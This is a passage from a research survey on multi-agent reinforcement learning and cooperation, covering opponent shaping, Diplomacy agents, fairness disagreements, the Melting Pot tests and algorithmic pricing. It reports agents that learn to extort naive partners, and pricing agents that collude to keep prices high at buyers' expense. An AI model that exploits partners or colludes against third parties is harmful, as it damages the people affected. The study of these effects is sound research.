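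As expected, groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners, no partner updates its policy during a series, so an agent has no learning to observe or influence, much as in ordinary self-play.

Permanent defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed group. Suppose all the learning-aware agents always defect, and one of them starts to cooperate sometimes after rounds in which only its partner cooperated. This changes nothing against another permanent defector, because that partner never cooperates. But it raises the agent's payoff against a naive learner, because the learner finds that cooperating is rewarded. In PSRO, the same kind of change left the payoff unchanged, so training did not favour it over plain defection.

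In eight further runs, agents that began with about a 1 per cent chance of cooperating in any situation did escape mutual defection. They quickly learned to shape naive partners, and only later began to cooperate in the opening round and with each other. Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium of this group either, since other strategies teach naive learners faster, but agents that started from tit-for-tat still ended up cooperating fully with each other. Mixed-pool training therefore changes which policies are stable by adding partners, rather than only selecting a better equilibrium of the original game.

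### Why LOLA cooperates when it looks only a little way ahead

The same two pressures explain why LOLA agents, which try to influence each other, end up cooperating rather than extorting each other. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking one or more naive learning steps from the partner's current policy. After a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, so the agent learns to cooperate with it. After 20 steps, the simulated partner has changed so much that the agent is in effect training against a naive learner, which leaves only the pressure to extort.

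Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this using exact gradients and LOLA-DICE, an improved version of the method. Pairs of agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but pairs that looked many steps ahead earned little because both agents were extortioners, not because they had returned to plain defection. When the researchers froze one of the 20-step agents and trained a new naive learner against it, the agent extorted the learner. Performance improved when they mixed in the ordinary gradient against the real partner, which restores the missing pressure.

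### Larger networks and a shared river

Exact gradients can be computed only when the game is simple and the policies are known. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also trained recurrent networks from sampled games, with naive learners as partners three quarters of the time. Over five runs, agents trained with COALA-PG extorted naive partners and cooperated with each other, although they had to infer their partner's type from the history of play. Against a naive partner, they defected little at first, then exploited its growing cooperation towards the end of the series.

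When the same networks learned with M-FOS or with the method that ignores the other parallel games, the whole group defected. COALA-PG agents also defected when the pool had no naive learners, so correct credit assignment and the mixed pool were both necessary. In a group with a COALA-PG agent, an M-FOS agent and naive learners, the first two cooperated with each other and earned about 0.85 each per round.

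Meulemans and colleagues also built CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game on a grid of 20 squares. Apples stop growing once three squares of the river are dirty, and either player can zap the other, which freezes it for five steps. COALA-PG agents playing with each other earned more, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained by the earlier methods.

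Naive partners in this game did more of the cleaning than the agent that shaped them. They still earned more than naive partners of agents trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and there was less zapping. Being shaped can therefore leave a partner better off, even when the work is divided unfairly.

### Strangers instead of naive learners

COALA-PG still needs a separate class of partners that update their weights while the learning-aware agent observes them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped this requirement in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their approach uses in-context learning, in which a network with memory adapts to its partner within a single game while its weights stay fixed. If the network adapts towards whatever gives it the most reward, it is playing an in-context best response, and another agent should be able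 to extort it as it would a naive learner.

To make agents adapt in this way, Weis and colleagues trained them against varied partners. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with one step of memory. The researchers drew the five probabilities that define each fixed strategy uniformly between 0 and 1. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the agents weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

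One of the two training methods was Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a standard form of policy gradient that also learns to estimate future reward. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, as in ordinary selfish training. The second, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), was new:

1. A recurrent network learns to predict everything in the agent's record of a game, namely the players' moves, the rewards and the agent's own next action. It starts from 200,000 games between random strangers.
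2. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds many times. This gives an estimate Q(a) of what each action a would earn.
3. If the network predicts that the agent would choose a with probability p(a), the agent instead chooses it with a probability proportional to p(a) · exp(βQ(a)), where β is 0.01. An action that promises 10 points more than the other therefore has its odds raised by about 10 per cent.
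4. After 20,000 new games, a fresh network trains on all the games so far, so its predictions of the agent's behaviour absorb the improvement. The cycle runs 30 times.

Over ten runs, both methods led the learning agents to cooperate with each other. Neither method gives the agent any information about its partner's rewards or parameters, and neither calculates how the partner will learn.

Weis and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. When they removed the strangers, so that agents trained only with another learner, both methods ended in mutual defection. This was the only change for A2C, but for PPI they also had to replace the initial training data with random sequences of moves.

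The other ablation kept the strangers but told each agent, before the game, either the stranger's five probabilities or that its partner was another learner. The agents again ended in mutual defection, so varied partners are not enough by themselves. An agent that knows what it is facing can choose the right reply to each stranger from the start and treat other learners separately, so it doesn't need to adapt during the game.

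### Testing the mechanism in stages

Weis and colleagues also tested the steps of the argument separately, again with ten runs for PPI.

In the first experiment, an agent trained only against strangers. It could find the best reply to each of several fixed strategies during a game, which shows that training against varied strangers teaches an agent to adapt.

Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, pushing it to cooperate while keeping the larger share. Under PPI, the extortioner earned only about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. It still did better than its victim and better than a defector facing a defector, which is enough to support the argument. Under A2C, the extortioner earned about 1.25, but its behaviour was irregular. Weis and colleagues suggest that it had found a complicated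 way to exploit this particular opponent, so the A2C result is weaker evidence that agents learn extortion in the usual sense.

Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Under PPI, cooperation increased within each game and over training. Under A2C, the pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some of the five runs later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The extortioners may also have worn down each other's willingness to punish, since this stage included no strangers. A2C agents in the full pool did reach cooperation, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

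### Is extortion what does the work?

The staged test shows that extortion can lead to cooperation under PPI, but not that it is why agents cooperate in the full pool. Partway through training in the full pool, both kinds of agent seemed to begin a game against another learner by trying to extort it, after which cooperation rose. Weis and colleagues interpret this as the mechanism that produces cooperation.

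A simpler explanation is also possible. Some random strangers reward cooperation, including about one in eight of those that respond only to their partner's last move. An agent without identity labels may learn to test each partner, then cooperate if the partner reciprocates and defect otherwise. Two such agents could end up cooperating without either trying to extort the other. Revealing identities would destroy this kind of cooperation too, because an agent would no longer have to treat learners as possible reciprocators. The ablation therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

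Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found that variety can produce cooperation without extortion or foresight. They simulated 2,500 selfish learners. Each learner had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another for after its partner defected. The benefit of a cooperative move was twice its cost, as in the running example. At every step, each learner followed the gradient of its average payoff against the whole population.

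When all the agents in a population learned at the same rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When their rates varied widely around the same average, it approached generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of defections. Every population first went through a phase in which nobody forgave defection, but slow learners still returned cooperation at that point. If enough of them remained, everyone else did better by cooperating, and the population recovered.

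Strangers that never learn are like learners with a learning rate of zero, so they too preserve reciprocity that selfish training would otherwise destroy. This may be part of their effect in the mixed pool, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the learners still defected against each other when Weis and colleagues revealed the partners' identities, even though the same strangers were present.

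### A learned update rule

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the combination of extortion and cooperation in a different kind of system. The researchers trained a network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match, using only the agent's own payoffs and the play it had observed. The basic pool of partners was 40 per cent copies of itself, 40 per cent naive learners, 10 per cent near-constant cooperators and 10 per cent near-constant defectors. The researchers later added partners trained to exploit it.

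In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agent ended up cooperating in 16 per cent of rounds against a naive learner, which cooperated in 93 per cent. The naive learner's high rate depended on changes in the agent's policy. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds. The agent cooperated almost completely with a copy of itself, and agents from different training runs cooperated with each other in much the same way.

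This result is poor evidence for the third step of the four-step argument, although it looks like the pattern the argument predicts. During training, whenever two copies of the agent met, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of their payoffs. That removes the conflict of interest between the copies, and the Coins experiments showed that agents trained on shared rewards cooperate without extortion. The agent's treatment of naive learners is more informative, because there it trained only on its own payoff.

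Their tournament also included a version of COALA-PG, which came last in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It was a reconstruction trained only to shape naive learners, so its result is not evidence of how COALA-PG performs when trained in a mixed pool. If anything, such results illustrate what happens without a mixed pool. In Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and both get 0 if neither swerves, M-FOS and a related method called SHAPER had the lowest scores against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that both had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against naive learners.

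### Agents that treat their own choice as evidence

PPI comes from a more ambitious theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. An ordinary agent in game theory treats its partner's current move as independent of its own. An "embedded agent" can treat its own choice as evidence about its partner's. If it thinks the partner may be a copy of itself, then learning that it is about to cooperate raises its estimate of the chance that the partner will too.

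This leads to a different notion of equilibrium, the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can be such an equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. If each agent believes that the other will cooperate if and only if it does so itself, both cooperate, and neither sees evidence against that belief.

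Under the theory's main theorem for repeated games, agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if they initially give some probability to the true course of play and consider every action possible. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their initial beliefs, as an example with two identical agents shows. Each agent gives probability α to its partner being a copy, and otherwise treats the partner's policy as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The agents care only about the current round, so the prospect of retaliation doesn't affect their choices.

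With the payoffs of the running example, cooperating is better once an agent thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to be a copy of itself. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the distribution always defects against a defector. If α is above m/(1 + m), the two agents defect for a time, notice that their moves always match, and then cooperate forever. Otherwise, they defect forever. For m = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09. The theory gives a reason to expect a high α. Its ideal agents favour simple descriptions, and a world with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents.

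Weis and colleagues prove that if PPI agents settle at a point where their networks predict play perfectly, the outcome is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. This offers limited reassurance, because permanent defection can also be such an equilibrium, and an agent can hold wrong beliefs about actions it never takes without ever correcting them. The proof makes use of this by letting agents believe that any untried action would bring the worst possible reward from then on.

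The theory also describes a route to cooperation through evidential reasoning rather than extortion, and PPI agents could in principle use either. A2C agents have no model that predicts their own actions in this way, but they cooperated in the same pool, so the result does not require this kind of reasoning.

### Why strangers might help where past selves did not

Piche and colleagues' language models also trained against more than one partner, in their case stored versions of themselves, but without the alignment term they still became greedy. Several differences between the two studies could explain why random strangers helped Weis and colleagues' agents, but these explanations are all conjecture.

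As a model becomes greedier during training, its earlier versions mostly fail to reward cooperation. If greedy play is the best reply to all of them, the model gains nothing by working out which one it is facing. With random, unfamiliar partners, the best reply varies from one to another, so an agent that adapts during the game earns more than one that doesn't.

The length of the games may also matter. Piche and colleagues' games lasted ten rounds. If it takes three rounds to find out how a partner responds, that is almost a third of the game, but only 3 per cent of a 100-round game. A direct test would be to train the same language models in long games against unlabelled partners that follow random fixed strategies, then repeat the training with labels.

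Long games could create a different problem for capable models. The games in Weis and colleagues' experiments always ended after 100 rounds, and the experiments relied on small networks behaving as if there were no fixed end. A language model that can count the rounds could learn to defect in the last one, and defection could then spread backward to earlier rounds. Ending each game at random would avoid this.

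### What the designer chooses

Most of this evidence comes from one game with two players and two moves. Weis and colleagues used networks with a memory of only 128 numbers, and for A2C they searched for the best training settings separately at each stage. The main sign that the approach extends to games in which cooperation takes many steps is the CleanUp-lite experiment, which used COALA-PG and naive learners rather than random strangers.

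The makeup of the pool is also a design decision. Strategies drawn uniformly at random include some that reciprocate and many that don't. If all the strangers ignored their partner's moves, defection would be the best reply to all of them, and an agent would have nothing to infer. None of these researchers worked out how many reciprocators a pool needs or how large the share of strangers must be. Weis and colleagues used a share of one half, and Meulemans and colleagues, whose strangers were naive learners, mostly used three quarters.

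The trained agents cooperate with partners that can resist exploitation, but remain able to exploit those that can't. Weis and colleagues' agents defected heavily once they had identified a stranger that did not reciprocate. Lee and colleagues' naive learner did even worse. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cooperation rates above give it about 0.6 per round, while it would have earned at least 1 by always defecting.

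A developer can assemble a mixed pool of partners alone, whereas reward sharing requires other developers' consent and Advantage Alignment requires data about their agents' rewards. But the learning partners in the pool come from the same training run, so if two developers each train this way, their agents will never have trained with each other.

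## Partners from outside the training run

Agents that train together can adapt to each other throughout the run. Their self-play score measures how well they do with partners that share their habits, but once deployed they may meet partners that don't. In the battle of the sexes, for example, an agent that has learned to go to the opera gets 0 with one that has learned to go to the football, however well both did in self-play.

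Researchers can reveal this problem through cross-play, where they pair agents from separate training runs that use the same method or different ones. They can also build held-out partners, which the agents never play with before the test.

### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, even a rival's, but the support has no effect unless it matches the move exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

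If a game of Diplomacy ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. The scores always add up to 1, so seven equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3 per cent. Because the total is fixed, Diplomacy can show that agents have incompatible conventions, but not that these make everyone worse off.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, far too many to examine. DORA therefore narrows them down:

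1. One neural network proposes likely combinations of orders for every player.
2. A second network estimates each player's final score from the positions that these orders would lead to. DORA uses the estimates to compute an approximate equilibrium among the proposed combinations.
3. DORA then changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time. If it finds a combination that earns more against the equilibrium, it adds the combination and computes the equilibrium again. This is the same idea as in PSRO, applied to a single turn.
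4. All players follow the equilibrium, with some random exploration, and both networks learn from the results.

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria. They invited top human players and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent in 13 games as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. However, an agent trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it about 90 per cent of the time.

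In the seven-player game, they tested one copy of an agent against six copies of another. DipNet imitates human play, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. The last agent used DORA's learning method but started from networks trained on human games. The table gives the single agent's average score as a percentage.

| Single agent | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-initialised agents |
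|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-initialised | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

A single DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots. It did better than average among DipNets, which are weaker, but scored less than half as much as a single SearchBot did among them. However, a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1 per cent, so DORA is not simply a weak player.

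The clearest evidence of clashing conventions comes from two DORA runs that differed only in their random seed. A single agent from one run scored 7.5 per cent among six from the other, and 3.2 per cent when the roles were reversed. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this can happen because two players attacking a third must agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and either arrangement works as long as both expect it. It therefore matters which equilibrium a run finds, unlike in the two-player version.

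### Anchoring play to human habits

Starting from human data helps, as the last row of the table shows, but ordinary self-play then drifts away from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that agents trained this way became worse at predicting human moves during training. The reward gave them no reason to keep a human convention if another worked equally well among copies of themselves.

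Their remedy was to keep a permanent anchor, a network trained to imitate human moves. The agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times a measure of how far its move probabilities are from the anchor's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The best policy under this objective chooses each move a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the anchor's probability for the move and Q(a) is the reward the agent expects from it. A large λ keeps the agent close to human play, and a small one lets it pursue reward.

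In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, suppose people cooperate 90 per cent of the time whatever their partner does, so the odds of cooperating under the anchor are 9 to 1. Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, so the agent's odds of cooperating are 9 · exp(−1/λ). At λ = 1 it cooperates about 77 per cent of the time, and at λ = 0.25 only 14 per cent. When λ is below about 0.46, it defects more often than it cooperates. Multiplying all the payoffs by four at λ = 1 also brings cooperation down to 14 per cent, so raising the stakes has the same effect as weakening the anchor.

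With a fixed anchor, cooperation stays at that level however long training lasts. If a developer used each newly trained policy as the next anchor, cooperation at λ = 1 would fall from 90 per cent to 77, then 55, then 31. An anchor can therefore limit or delay the effect of the incentive to defect without removing the incentive.

Human data can do more if people reciprocate. Suppose they cooperate 90 per cent of the time after their partner cooperates and 30 per cent after it defects. The gap of 0.6 is above the 0.53 needed to make cooperation worthwhile at γ = 0.95, so the reward and the anchor now both favour cooperation.

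An anchor is also better at settling conventions than at overcoming the temptation to defect. Suppose two drivers get 1 each if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, and 80 per cent of people in the data drive on the left. Without an anchor, two agents that both drive on the right have no reason to change. With λ = 0.25, each starts to drive on the left slightly more often than its partner does, and they keep adjusting until both drive on the left more than 99 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, the anchor is too weak to move them from the right. In the dilemma, agents with the same λ of 0.25 cooperated only 14 per cent of the time.

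### The tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues used this method to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. During planning, the agent treats the players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some close to human habit and others that put more weight on reward. But it chooses its own moves with a very low λ, usually 0.0001. Expected scores lie between 0 and 1. If one move's expected score is 0.01 higher than another's, λ = 0.1 raises its odds of being chosen over the other by about 10 per cent, while λ = 0.0001 makes that choice almost certain.

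Diplodocus thus follows human conventions mainly because doing so raises its score when its partners follow them too. In a one-shot dilemma, an agent built this way would defect. If its partner cooperated 77 per cent of the time, the agent's average payoff would be 1.54 and the partner's would be −0.77.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each agent played 50 games, each against six people, and all players were anonymous. The table includes BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against an imitation of human play. The ranks are among the 43 participants who played at least five games and are based on a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions.

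| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The tournament shows a large gap between Diplodocus and DORA, but its standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points are too large to establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. In a separate test against a varied population of other agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent and BRBot scored 18 per cent, with standard errors of about 1 point.

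Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

### Cooperators who disagree about fairness

Human data can settle which convention to use only if people share one, and in bargaining they may not. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies an unequal version of the battle of the sexes. Two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and both get 0 if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2.

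Several reasonable standards of fairness conflict here. Bach has the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. If the players choose between the two with a coin toss that both can see, they average 3 and 1.5, which gives the highest product of payoffs. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers separately train their agents on conflicting standards.

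Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained versions of amTFT, an agent that punishes a partner once the partner's gains from defecting exceed a limit. Some versions aimed for the highest total payoff, and others penalized inequality. An earlier draft of their paper, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, gives the average payoffs per round over 40 training runs.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
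|---|---|---|
| Same run, both maximise the total | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Separate runs, both maximise the total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Separate runs, both avoid inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Separate runs, different standards | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with different standards got nothing, although each was willing to cooperate on its own terms. LOLA agents, which shape each other's learning, had a similar problem without being given a standard. Some runs settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on taking turns. Agents from the same run averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34, while agents from separate runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs still cooperated, since all these standards lead to mutual cooperation there. Good cross-play in that game is therefore weak evidence of good cross-play in games with several ways to cooperate.

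Punishment can make such disagreements worse. In a version of Coins where cooperation benefits one player more, the fairest arrangement lets the other player occasionally take an extra coin. The amTFT agents that maximised the players' total reward classified some of these moves as defection and punished them.

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow more than one standard. Their modified amTFT starts with one standard from a list of acceptable ones. If its partner seems to be following another standard on the list, it picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no standard on the list. Two such agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common.

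However, a flexible agent gives a stubborn partner what it wants. The draft by Stastny and colleagues shows this with agents that announce which standards they accept before playing, then choose at random among the ones they share. In the table, a firm player accepts only the standard that suits it best, and a flexible player accepts both.

| | Second player firm | Second player flexible |
|---|---|---|
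| First player firm | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First player flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

The developers' choice between firm and flexible agents is a game of Chicken, in which each does better by choosing the opposite type from the other. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each developer chooses a firm agent one time in three. Their agents then fail to agree one time in nine and get average payoffs of 2.67 and 1.33, less than each would get if both were flexible. When players care only about matching, flexibility has no such disadvantage, because neither loses by accepting the other's convention.

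The method also depends on a list of standards that the developer writes in advance, and the agents need to know each other's rewards.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test with held-out partners. The suite has 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Developers can train agents in the games as much as they like, but the agents don't meet the scenarios' other players until the test. These players are bots that Leibo and colleagues trained to behave in particular ways. In the river-cleaning game, for example, one bot cleans only if others are cleaning.

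There are three kinds of scenario. In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the bots, which tests whether the agents keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar players join. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the agents may have to adapt to unfamiliar conventions. In universalisation mode, copies of a single agent fill every place. This exposes groups that rely on fixed roles, since copies of an agent that only cleans the river would never pick apples.

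Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial one that maximised the group's average reward. The prosocial agents mostly scored lower in the tests. In the Stag Hunt and a version of the battle of the sexes, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well as their selfish counterparts in self-play, but their scores with strangers were much closer to those of random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them. But in the river-cleaning game, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

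The main score counts only the rewards of the agents under test. This puts prosocial training at a disadvantage, because the bots usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents. The exceptions were mostly games that required close teamwork, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful partners.

### Two contests

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of the games and 51 held-out scenarios. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, 8 beat the best earlier result. The winning team wrote separate rules for each game instead of training its agents, including ways to tell its own agents from the bots.

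High-scoring teams, especially those that used hand-written rules, often left the bots with low rewards. In a game about dividing territory, two agents from the same team first eliminated the only bot and then shared the land peacefully. The score rewarded them for cooperating with each other. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that they should have used several measures of welfare. They also found that the top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others.

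The next contest, in 2024, tested language models in text-based situations such as haggling, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. All 25 teams used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the code around it, such as its memory and prompts.

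The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points each. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the development scenarios, which suggests the participants had tuned their code too closely to those scenarios. Gemma 2 is small and old by now, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

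### One defector among language models

Language models can also behave differently with other models than with copies of themselves. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) also includes a cross-play experiment, in which the same four models played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in every pairing. The three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated with each other in every round, as they had with copies of themselves. The fourth, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, defected almost every time.

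Every pairing that included the small model collapsed into mutual defection. The reported distances from equilibrium imply that its larger partner cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds on average. The larger models therefore did not cooperate unconditionally, which self-play could not have revealed. Their quick retaliation protected them from exploitation, but they did not resume cooperating because the small model kept defecting.

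The paper describes defection as contagious in mixed populations, but its experiment had only two players at a time, and it doesn't show whether models that had met a defector would go on to defect against others. The models were also fairly old, and the clear split appeared when they answered without reasoning first. The larger models' habit was tied to the names of the moves, so agents from different developers may cooperate in such a test only because they learned similar associations from human text, and those associations may not help in situations without such labels.

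The models also shared a convention in the battle of the sexes. In 11 of the 12 pairings of different models, they met mostly or always at the opera, the first player's favourite, whichever model played first. The opera was also the first option in the prompt, so the models may have picked the first item on the list. If so, two agents whose developers listed the options in different orders would go to different places.

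## When the agents cooperate at other people's expense

Social welfare has so far meant the sum of the players' payoffs. That sum leaves out people who are affected by the game but don't play it, such as the customers of two competing firms.

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. The two fishers whose price fell as their catch rose were an example. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If one firm produces 4, the other earns q(8 − q) by producing q, so it earns the most by also producing 4. The competitive equilibrium is therefore for both to produce 4. Their joint profit is highest when each produces 3, for a total of 6, which is also what a monopolist would produce.

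The table adds consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Here it equals half the square of total output.

| | Both produce 4 | One produces 4, the other 3 | Both produce 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Profits | 16 and 16 | 20 and 15 | 18 and 18 |
| Consumer surplus | 32 | 24.5 | 18 |
| Profits plus consumer surplus | 64 | 59.5 | 54 |

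If the firms can choose only between producing 3 and producing 4, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which producing 3 is cooperation. As in the running example, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 1/2. But compared with both producing 4, cooperation gains the firms a combined 4 and loses their customers 14. The equilibrium in which both firms produce 4 is therefore better overall when customers are counted, even though it is worse for the firms.

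Changing the firms' rewards can therefore harm buyers. If each firm gives its rival's profit half the weight of its own, joint profit rises to 98 per cent of the maximum and consumer surplus falls from 32 to 23.5. If both firms instead maximise the bottom row of the table, they produce 12 in total, the price drops to 0, and buyers get a surplus of 72 while the firms earn nothing.

### Pricing agents that learn to charge more

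Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether independent Q-learners would raise prices without being told to. Two firms sold similar products, and each firm's agent chose one of 15 prices each period. The agent saw its own profit and both firms' prices from the previous period. It knew nothing about demand, could not send messages, and treated its rival as part of the environment. Agents explored at random less often as training went on, and a run ended once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. At mid-range settings, runs took 850,000 periods on average.

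The agents earned between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make above the competitive equilibrium, depending on the learning rate and the amount of exploration. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the share was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

Two control experiments suggested that the agents had learned to reward and punish each other. Agents without memory and short-sighted agents both earned little more than the competitive profit. The short-sighted agents reached only 16 per cent at a discount factor of 0.35, and rounding prices to the nearest available value could account for most of that.

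Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent in each trained pair to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the agent that had undercut earned less total profit than it would have by keeping its price. Calvano and colleagues concluded that prices stayed high because the agents had learned to punish undercutting, which is what economists usually mean by collusion.

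### Retaliation or unfinished learning

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market, where the cost is 1, the competitive price about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. They found that the agents charged about 1.78 on average and that a forced price cut was again followed by a price war. But when they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. This does not refute retaliation, since any departure from the usual prices may trigger a punishment rule, but punishing a price increase seems an odd way to keep prices high.

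The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each agent's move depends only on the last pair of prices, and there are 225 possible pairs. For 914 of the trained pairs of agents, play led to the same long-run prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every starting point, so prices would have come back after any disturbance.

The most damaging test is whether undercutting is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. They then calculated the best possible strategy against each frozen agent, which may include undercutting repeatedly, and found that it would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Both agents were already playing a best response in only one pair. In five further pairs, trained until their strategies were stable, the best strategy would still have raised profits by an average of 10.4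 per cent.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which about half the runs in the main setting ended in an equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier test looked only for single profitable departures. They may be right, but Calvano and colleagues describe their test as a comparison with best responses, so the disagreement is not fully resolved.

The agents can miss more profitable strategies because they have almost stopped exploring by the time their strategies settle, so their estimates for untried moves stay wrong. The high prices then survive partly because neither agent tries other prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier work in which learners with limited exploration reached high prices even though they kept too little information to make threats.

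On balance, the agents deter the simplest kind of undercutting, but most pairs are probably not in an equilibrium held up by retaliation. Buyers pay the higher price either way, but what would lower it depends on the cause, because habits that two agents formed together may not survive a change of partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different runs and stopped them from learning further, the markup over the competitive price fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the monopoly markup. In an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, the re-paired agents kept learning. Their profits collapsed at first, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

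### Why these agents cooperate when others defect

Policy-gradient learners in the repeated dilemma mostly end up defecting, so it is surprising that such simple agents do better. Part of the explanation is that much of what they learn may not be reciprocity. The game and the learning rule may also help.

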